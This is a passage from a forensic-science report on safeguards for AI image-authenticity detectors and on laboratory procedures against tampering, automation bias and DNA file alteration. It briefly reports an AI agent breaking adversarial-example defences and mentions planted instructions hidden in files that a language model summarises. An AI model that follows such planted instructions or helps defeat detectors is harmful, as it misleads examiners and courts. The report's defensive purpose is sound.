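A second check compares the picture's feature vector with those of the training examples. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the picture's vector, μ is the average vector of a class such as "real" or "generated", and Σ describes how much the features normally vary, separately and together. The software uses the distance to the nearest class (*ReMaD*, 2026). Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated feature by 0.1. A picture one unit from the average on the first feature has an ordinary distance of 1, but a picture one unit away on the second has a distance of 10, and the software warns that it is unfamiliar.

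A check that flags unfamiliar inputs is useful because the detector's own confidence can be misleading. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that classifiers often misclassify such inputs with high confidence. However, it also found that the features often violate the Mahalanobis method's assumption that every class follows a bell curve with the same spread.

A check for unfamiliar inputs may miss pictures from a new generator. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, measured how far 800 real and 700 generated pictures lay from their nearest neighbours among 1,000 other real pictures. The distance separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.568 (0.5 is chance). They used the distance to detect fakes, not to warn that a picture differs from a detector's training data. They also measured it with a general-purpose network, so a detector's own features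 might do better.

An attacker can also reduce the distance on purpose. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made pictures that people could hardly recognise but that a classifier still labelled as before, with high confidence. Two checks based on the classifier's output flagged none of them, while the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. When Borji adapted the attack to the distance check, it evaded that check too and succeeded just as often. These rates do not apply to forensic detectors, because a forger wants almost the opposite: a convincing picture with a wrong label. But the distance is computed from a picture the forger controls, so he can try to lower it along with the detector's score.

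### Stability under small changes

For the third check, the software makes several copies of the file, such as one slightly smaller and one recompressed, and scores each one. If the copies of the warehouse photograph score 0.42, 0.61 and 0.38 and the threshold is 0.5, the verdict depends on processing that should not affect it, so the software warns the examiner.

Image preparation alone can greatly change how well a detector performs. In one of Zhou and Wang's tests, resizing images instead of cropping them at their original resolution raised a detector's AUC from 0.53 to 0.91 for images from the generator BigGAN, but lowered it from 0.99 to 0.83 for images from the generator Midjourney.

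A stable result can still be wrong. Zhou and Wang also tested a method that adds noise to a picture and treats small changes in its features as a sign of authenticity. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUC was 0.53 with faint noise, 0.41 with more noise and 0.15 with strong noise. At the two higher levels, the fakes were more stable than real photographs, so the method tended to rank the fakes as more authentic.

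The check works best against attacks that push the score just past the threshold. Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier* that getting a manipulated picture past an ordinary two-class detector took a typical change of 0.19 of a brightness level per pixel, while giving it the score of a median genuine picture took 0.32, which is still invisible. Recompression may not undo such changes. In tests by Demchenko and colleagues, light compression helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression cancelled the benefit.

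### Agreement among detectors

Software can also run several detectors on the same file and warn the examiner if their verdicts differ. This works only if the detectors rely on different traces. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, every attack computed on a single detector left at least one of the other six almost unaffected, lowering its AUC by no more than 7.5%. Attacks computed on several detectors at once removed this protection.

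Reconstruction-based detectors use a different trace from ordinary classifiers: the error left when an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, processes the picture. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which tends to rebuild the generator's own pictures more accurately than photographs, so the detector treats a small error as a sign that a picture is generated. Demchenko and colleagues defeated three such detectors by making fakes harder to rebuild. Changes computed with one autoencoder also worked against others, so agreement among these three detectors would be little reassurance.

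Pairing one of these detectors with an ordinary classifier should work better, because the attack may not fool classifiers. Demchenko and colleagues left open whether one picture could fool both kinds, but they found that hiding one trace can create another. One detector can also measure how well a diffusion model removes noise from the picture. This second score became better at exposing altered fakes as the attack grew stronger, but it helped much less against the attack that directly increased the rebuilding error.

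Combining the scores does not always help. Zhou and Wang averaged two complementary scores and got an AUC of 0.829, slightly below the 0.835 of the better score alone, because the other score ranked some generators' fakes the wrong way round. In *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026) tested software that chooses which detector to trust for each video. They used 22 datasets, and the apparent gains vanished when they kept whole families of data out of training.

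Disagreement can also miss the most ordinary errors. If two detectors both put the probability of a fake at 50%, they agree perfectly but provide no information. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, split the uncertainty of the average prediction into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each detector + disagreement

If two detectors both report 50%, their total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it from the individual detectors. If one reports 90% and the other 10%, the total is also 1 bit, but 0.47 comes from the individual detectors and 0.53 from their disagreement. In simulations where reviewers could check 10% of the cases, choosing those with the most disagreement found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than choosing those with the most total uncertainty. The simulations included no real detectors and no attacker. A laboratory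 could use total uncertainty to find ordinary errors and keep disagreement as a separate warning of an attack on one detector.

### Abstention

The last of the five checks compares the tool's confidence with a set level. If the confidence is lower, the tool gives no verdict and passes the file to an examiner.

Farooq, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning*, built a detector that combines a general visual model, a check that facial features are consistent with each other, and a model of how facial and low-level traces normally relate. They trained it to report more uncertainty when these three disagree. On a dataset it had not trained on, leaving out the least certain 10% of videos raised its AUC from 0.957 to 0.979. The same step using another detector's ordinary confidence scores raised the AUC only from 0.951 to 0.958, so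 it matters how the software computes uncertainty. However, *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) notes that few deepfake studies have tested whether their uncertainty scores pick out the errors.

Farooq and colleagues tested unfamiliar datasets and ordinary damage such as blur, but not deliberate attacks. An attacker who pushes a score far past the threshold also raises the tool's confidence, so the tool will not abstain. Someone who wants to keep a genuine photograph out of a case can degrade it until the tool gives no verdict.

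### Robust training

Developers can also make the detector itself harder to fool. In robust training, also called adversarial training, they attack their own model at each step and teach it to give the right answer anyway:

minimise the average over training examples of [ the largest L(f(x + δ), y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The inner part finds the worst small change δ to each example, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the resulting loss. The protection depends on the attacks used in training. Borji found that a robustly trained model classified 45% of pictures correctly under ordinary small attacks, but was no better at resisting his large ones. More rounds of training do not necessarily solve the problem. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) repeatedly attacked a detector of adversarial examples and retrained it on the results, but could still find new examples that evaded it every time.

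### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove that no sufficiently small change will alter a result. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. If that answer has a clear majority, a small change to the picture cannot overturn it. The guarantee holds for any change smaller than the certified radius:

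R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer, pB is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then:

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

R measures the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, with black as 0 and full brightness as 1. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.32 covers a change of one brightness level to about 4% of the colour values. Changing all of them by one level has a length of 1.52, far outside the guarantee. Carlini and Farid needed to change less than 11% of the pixels by one level to get nearly all fakes past their detector, so this radius would not rule out their attack.

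The noise can also hide the forensic traces that many detectors need. At σ = 0.25, its typical size is 64 brightness levels, while the traces are around one level or fainter. Reducing σ to 0.01 would preserve more of the trace, but with the same probabilities the radius would shrink to 0.013, enough to cover a one-level change in only ten colour values. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that even for ordinary pictures, smoothing tends to work poorly unless developers train the classifier on noisy examples. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a variant that removes the noise before classification, but a denoiser might remove the forensic trace too.

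The calculation is also slow. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), it takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and the software has up to about a 0.1% chance of certifying a result wrongly. A laboratory could do this for one disputed photograph but probably not for all 50,000 on the phone. *LipNeXt* avoids both problems by limiting how quickly the network's output can change with its input, but this also protects only against small changes.

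The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, so smoothing can certify a mistake, such as a detector classifying a picture from a new generator as real. The guarantee also doesn't cover a face morph, because the morph differs from each person's original photograph by far more than R. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an extension of smoothing to geometric changes, and *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes one to malicious programs. Each extension still covers only the kind of change described in its proof.

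### A detector with three opinions

An ordinary detector assigns every picture to one of two classes, even a picture unlike anything in its training data. The one-and-a-half-class detector is designed to avoid this. *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2019) adapted it to image forensics from earlier work on spam and malware. One classifier separates original from manipulated pictures, a second is trained only on originals, and a third only on manipulated pictures. A final classifier combines their scores and accepts a picture as original only if the combination resembles that of known originals.

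Lorch and colleagues tested an attacker who knew everything about the detector, and the attack succeeded on all 100 enlarged pictures. In theory, an attacker has to fool all three classifiers. The classifier trained only on originals still rejected 81 of the altered pictures, but the final classifier accepted them because its boundary was too loose. If a laboratory demanded scores typical of genuine pictures, the design was weaker than an ordinary two-class detector. Scoring as high as the lowest quarter of originals required a typical change of 0.27 of a brightness level per pixel, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary detector.

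The researchers then replaced the final classifier with a rule requiring all three scores to pass. This raised the change needed to get past the detector from 0.22 to 0.26 of a level, and to 0.48 at the strictest setting, but at least 99 of the 100 attacks still succeeded. A change of only 0.04 was enough to fool a modern neural network. None of the detectors had trained on attacked pictures, so this was a demanding test of how they handle an unfamiliar attack.

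### Perfect scores against familiar attacks

*Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, 2025) used a much easier test. The paper's detector was trained on six kinds of processing: recompression, slight warping, smoothing of edges, colour changes, social media conversion, and "regraining", which removes a picture's noise and adds artificial grain. For each training picture, the software tried three of these and used the one that caused the largest error. When classifying a new picture, it averages the scores of three slightly altered copies. Averaging makes the result steadier, but an examiner would need to see the spread of the scores to know whether they conflicted.

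The detector had an AUC of 1.00 on the original test pictures and under all six kinds of processing, and its lowest accuracy was 99.2%. But it had been trained on the same six kinds. The 240 test pictures showed different people from the training pictures, but the researchers did not test the detector on any generator left out of training or try an attack designed to defeat it. The results therefore show that training on known processing works, but they are little evidence of how the detector would perform against a new generator or an informed attacker.

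The threshold also mattered. At the default of 0.5, the detector was 94.2% accurate on regrained pictures, which means it made 14 errors. It missed no regrained fakes even at 0.857, the higher threshold the researchers finally chose, so at 0.5 it must have classified 14 of the 118 real pictures (12%) as fake. Some phones similarly replace natural noise with artificial noise in portrait mode, so the detector might make the same error on a genuine portrait.

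### Attackers who know about the check

The main objection to all these checks is that similar defences have repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks, those designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples by searching for changes that fooled both the classifier and the detection method. Some of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

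Later researchers tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but often too weakly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted such tests. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows that if a check reliably catches attacks up to a certain size, it is possible in principle to build a classifier that gives the right answer under attacks of half that size, though it might be too slow to use. A claim to have built a very strong check therefore implies a breakthrough in classification, and a hidden weakness in the test is often the more likely explanation.

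Adaptive attacks are becoming easier to automate, so defences are less protected from them. Tramèr and colleagues argued that these attacks need careful adjustment by hand and cannot be automated, but in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises and 9 of 51 taken from real research code. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so current ones would probably break more than 9 of the 51.

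The best counterargument is that these attackers had the defence's code and could keep trying. A typical suspect has neither advantage, so a check may still catch the suspect even if an expert could defeat it. The laboratory's advantage is smaller if it uses published detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues also warn that passing their benchmark does not show that a detector is robust, although failing it is strong evidence that it is not.

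The table gives an overall judgement of each method.

| Method | Distribution shift | Careless attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Catches poor or heavily processed files | Catches crude laundering | Fails |
| Distance from training data | Catches some unfamiliar material | Catches some | Fails in Borji's test |
| Stability | Catches verdicts that depend on processing | Catches scores just past the threshold | Fails if the attack goes further |
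| Agreement across different traces | Catches some | The most useful of the five checks | Fails if the attack covers all the detectors |
| Abstention | Catches uncertain errors, not confident ones | Catches borderline scores | Fails if the attack raises confidence |
| Robust training | Helps with the changes used in training | Helps with similar attacks | Makes some attacks harder |
| Randomised smoothing | No guarantee | Withstands changes smaller than R | Withstands changes smaller than R |

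Only smoothing and similar certified methods are proven to withstand an informed attacker, but their guarantees cover only small changes, which is probably not enough to protect most forensic detectors. A warning from any of the five checks is a good reason not to rely on a score, but the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that nobody tampered with the file.

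## Laboratory procedures that expose tampering and error

A forger can keep adjusting a picture until it fools a detector, but has much less control over another camera's footage or a hash that an officer logged on the day of the seizure. A laboratory can check a tool's result against such records. It can also have examiners reach their own view before they see the tool's result.

### What a hash proves

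A custody record lists everyone who held an item, when and for what purpose. For digital evidence, the laboratory also logs a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. With a modern algorithm, it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash.

Suppose someone pasted a suspect into a photograph of a warehouse on 3 March, and police seized the phone that held it and hashed the phone's contents on 10 March. If the hash still matches in November, nobody has changed the photograph since 10 March, but the match cannot reveal the edit made on 3 March.

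The laboratory must keep the file's hash out of reach of anyone who can alter the file, or that person could replace both. A digital signature gives stronger protection. The device that creates the file signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature for an altered file without the secret key.

### DNA files that could be rewritten

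Without such a record, changes to a DNA data file may go unnoticed. A genetic analyser measures fluorescent light from DNA fragments and saves the readings in a file, together with metadata such as the sample's name and the date. Analysis software plots the readings as a chart of peaks, which analysts interpret as a DNA profile. In August 2026, four researchers reported that someone with access to these files can change the readings, and that commonly used analysis software will open the altered file without a warning (University of New Haven, *The DNAForge Vulnerability*, 2026).

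The researchers altered files from a public DNA collection. They swapped readings between files, combined two people's readings to imitate a mixed sample, and added a third person to an existing mixture. The altered files kept the metadata of real ones. An AI chatbot wrote all the code. Forensic Magazine's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* reports that the first successful change took about 45 minutes and that one combined file appeared untouched since 2015.

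The files contain checksums, but none of the three analysis programs in the test refused an altered file or warned about it. A checksum inside a file offers little protection anyway, because someone who changes the readings can change the checksum too. According to the researchers' disclosure letter (University of New Haven, 2026), an alteration is detectable only if a separate system recorded a hash or something similar beforehand and someone later checks that record. Even an outside expert who reviews the data is unlikely to notice the change.

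The manufacturer, Thermo Fisher Scientific (2026), replied on July 31 with a security bulletin. It released updates that add digital signatures to five products, but no updates for three older products that it no longer supports. If laboratories cannot update, the company advises them to maintain a secure chain of custody, encrypt stored files and restrict access. Encryption keeps the data confidential, but the researchers warn that it does not prove a file is authentic.

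The signatures protect only new files. The Next Web's *A flaw in crime-lab software let AI rewrite DNA evidence* (2026) notes that an attacker would need access to a laboratory's systems and some knowledge of DNA testing, which suggests an insider or an intruder. Thermo Fisher knows of no case in which anyone exploited the flaw, but an alteration may leave no trace. For older files, the researchers recommend checking custody documents, instrument logs and analysts' notes. A laboratory that still has the physical sample can also retest it.

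Insiders have falsified DNA records. A former Colorado analyst received a 10-year sentence for manipulating DNA data (Associated Press, *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data*, 2026). Prosecutors had to review hundreds of cases, and at least one murder conviction was overturned. A draft report by the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2026) found that a Texas analyst had altered a DNA record to conceal contamination. Restricting access to authorised staff does not prevent insider tampering, so the people who work with the files should not control the hash log.

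### Checks that do not depend on the AI tool

A phone that took the warehouse photograph probably holds other traces of it. Phones typically keep a database of their pictures, along with small preview images. An examiner can check whether the photograph fits between the ones before and after it, and whether its preview shows the same scene, since a forger who edited the picture may have forgotten to change the preview. The phone's location records should also show that it was near the warehouse that evening.

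The file's metadata may name the phone's software version. If the manufacturer released that version a month after the supposed date of the photograph, the metadata contradicts that date. The file's structure, meaning the order of its parts and its compression settings, can also show which program last saved it. If that was an editing program, the file is not the camera's original, although the owner may only have cropped the photograph. A careful forger can imitate metadata and structure, so a contradiction is stronger evidence of alteration than agreement is of authenticity.

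Signed provenance records can protect a picture from an earlier point than a laboratory's hash can. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program attaches a signed record of how it created or edited the file. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) describes gaps in such records and in watermarks. Some commercial generators do not take part, people can run other generators on their own computers without any marking, and reprocessing a picture can remove a watermark. Many genuine photographs have no signed record, so a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Even a valid signature authenticates the file but not the scene, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen.

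Another recording of the same event can expose a forgery that every tool missed. For example, footage from a security camera across the road might show that a van seen in the disputed video was never parked there, or that a man in it wore a different coat. The second recording has to come from an independent source, since one person could have forged both to match.

A second method of analysis helps most if it relies on different traces from the first. For example, after running a detector on a photograph, an examiner can check whether the shadows and perspective are consistent. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels may reverse the detector's result, but the shadows and perspective stay the same.

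### Automation bias

Because of automation bias, examiners may overlook a contradiction if the software has already given them an answer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment in which researchers ran database searches and shuffled the candidates before showing them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was listed first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

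Stewart and Kukucka tested 149 members of the public on simulated face searches. Each participant compared a robber's picture with three candidates, all presumably innocent, who had been randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, and the average ratings were 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 respectively. But the scores did not affect whom they identified, as each of the three received about a third of the identifications.

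Information about a candidate's past had more influence. In a second task, the candidate with a supposed record of similar crimes received 51% of the identifications, while the other two received 26% and 23%. The two tasks used different faces, so a criminal record may not always be more misleading than a score. In both tasks, most participants identified an innocent person (74% in the first and 57% in the second).

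The evidence on experts is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work. But the fingerprint examiners were also experts doing a familiar task, so a laboratory should not assume that its staff are immune to the bias.

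People can also trust a tool too little. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants did better with a simulated face-matching system than without it, but worse than the system did alone. They overruled many of its correct answers, and often failed to correct its mistakes even on pairs that people normally find easy.

### Lookalikes that pass a strict threshold

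Human reviewers make mistakes even when they don't see the tool's answer. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained people on pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the most lenient range of thresholds and 21% of those from the strictest. A strict threshold removes the obvious mistakes, so the remaining false matches are the closest lookalikes. The reviewers also accepted only 67% of the true matches.

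Lowering the threshold would let more false matches get past reviewers, even though they accept a smaller share of them. If the algorithm wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs at a lenient setting and reviewers accept 8.5% of these, about 85 false matches per million comparisons get through. At a strict setting, with one false match in 100,000 and 21% accepted, only about two do. The study used high-quality pictures, and both the software and the reviewers would probably do worse with surveillance footage.

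The number of candidates also affects examiners' accuracy. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a study of Australian face examiners in which longer lists, up to 100 faces, led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications. Michigan State Police had a list of 243 candidates in the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested, and the examiner chose number nine.

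### People and AI models judging everyday evidence

A June 2026 study by Tan and colleagues measured how well people and AI models recognise fake evidence in civil disputes. They collected 200 real photographs of things like damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had each of six image generators produce a counterpart to every photograph. 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated pictures, and four general-purpose AI models judged all 1,400.

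| Judged by | Real pictures rejected | Generated pictures accepted | Accepted from the hardest generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.8% | 34.6% | 51.5% |
| AI models, on average | 0% | 55.9% | 94.1% |

People rejected 51.3% of the real receipts (95% confidence interval 42% to 60%). They gave written reasons such as creases, warped paper and badly aligned text, all of which are normal on a printed receipt. Participants knew that some of the pictures might be AI-generated, which may have made them more suspicious, but a juror who has just heard a lawyer suggest that a receipt is fake might be suspicious too.

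The models' "real" verdicts were weak evidence. They called every real picture real, but on average they also called 55.9% of the fakes real, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 in favour of a real picture. For the generator whose fakes were hardest to detect, the ratio was about 1.06. The models' stated confidence was also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% of the time at level 7, the highest confidence level. Newer models may do better.

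Using several models added little, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. People and models more often erred on different pictures, so using both is better than using either alone. But both got the same 15.2% of the pictures wrong, and further inspection would not have resolved those. Trained examiners might do better than these participants, and the study did not include criminal evidence such as surveillance footage.

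### Deciding before seeing the result

In blind review, the examiner studies the evidence and records a conclusion before seeing the tool's result. The examiner may change the conclusion afterwards, but the record must show the change and the reason for it. If an examiner calls a photograph "probably edited" and then switches to "genuine" after seeing a detector's score, the record lets a court examine that decision.

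*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction. They changed their answer in only a minority of cases. The computer's stated accuracy of just 68% may partly explain their reluctance. Deciding first makes a judgement more independent, but it may lead examiners to ignore a tool's correct result.

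Face searches cannot be completely blind because the software chooses the candidates. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores and biographical details and shuffling the faces. A second examiner should then repeat the comparison without knowing the first one's conclusion. If a phone holds 50,000 images, a laboratory cannot realistically review them all blind, but it can do so for the few on which the case depends.

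### Planted test cases

Ordinary casework seldom reveals an examiner's mistakes, because nobody knows the right answer. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding to the candidate list faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had already died, so that identifying one of them is an obvious mistake. If a list contains five such faces and five other innocent people, an examiner who picks one at random will choose a planted face half the time. Over many cases, the laboratory can therefore estimate how often its examiners identify the wrong person.

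A laboratory can test a content sorter by adding known weapon pictures to a working copy of the phone's data. If it plants 60 pictures and the sorter finds them all, the upper 95% confidence limit on the sorter's miss rate for similar pictures is about 5%. The planted pictures should resemble those on the phone, and the laboratory needs a list of them so that it can keep them out of the evidence.

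### A checklist for the warehouse photograph

The order of these procedures matters because a hash cannot reveal changes made before it was computed, and an examiner who has seen the tool's score can no longer judge the evidence blind.

1. Log who has held the phone, copy its data, and hash the copy before any tool opens it. This can reveal later changes in the laboratory.
2. Find the photograph on the phone and check its preview, database entry, metadata, file structure and any signed record. This can reveal a planted or edited file and a false time or place.
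3. Compare the file's quality and history with the conditions under which the laboratory validated its tools. This can reveal distribution shift.
4. Have an examiner study the photograph and record a conclusion before seeing any scores. A later change of mind can reveal automation bias.
5. Run the authenticity detector, check that its score is stable, and add a method that uses different traces. This can reveal a forgery or an attack on one detector, but not one that fools both methods.
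6. Compare the sensor noise with the suspect's phone and with others of the same model, then run the triangle test on the owner's available photographs. The comparison can reveal a false match from shared processing, and the triangle test a copied fingerprint.
7. Show examiners the face candidates without scores, in random order and with planted innocent faces. This can reveal a tendency to pick a lookalike.
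8. Open the files behind each important statement in the language model's summary, both as displayed and as extracted text, because planted instructions may be visible in only one form. Also search for relevant messages that the summary left out.
9. Compare the result with other cameras, location records and witnesses. This can reveal a mask, a staged scene or a forgery that passed every earlier step.

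### What the report should state

A reader can judge a result only if the report explains how the examiner obtained it and what the tests covered. The table shows entries for a hypothetical authenticity detector.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Detector A, version 4.2 |
| Settings | Threshold 0.5, original resolution, no cropping |
| Validation conditions | 600 real and 600 generated phone pictures, JPEG quality 70 to 100; 1% of real pictures flagged (95% interval 0.4% to 2.2%), 20% of generated ones missed |
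| Whether the item falls within them | Yes for compression; no for lighting, because few of the test pictures showed night scenes |
| Manipulations tested for | Full generation, pasted regions and a copied sensor fingerprint |
| Manipulations not tested for | Changes computed to fool the detector, and a staged scene |

The report should also list every other detector the laboratory ran, including any that disagreed, and state what the examiner concluded before seeing the scores. If it includes a language model's summary, it should give the model's version, the instructions the examiner gave the model and the model's permissions.

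Examiners should conclude only what their tests support. They can defend "We found no sign of the manipulations we tested for" but not "The photograph is authentic", because the second statement also rules out manipulations that nobody tested for.
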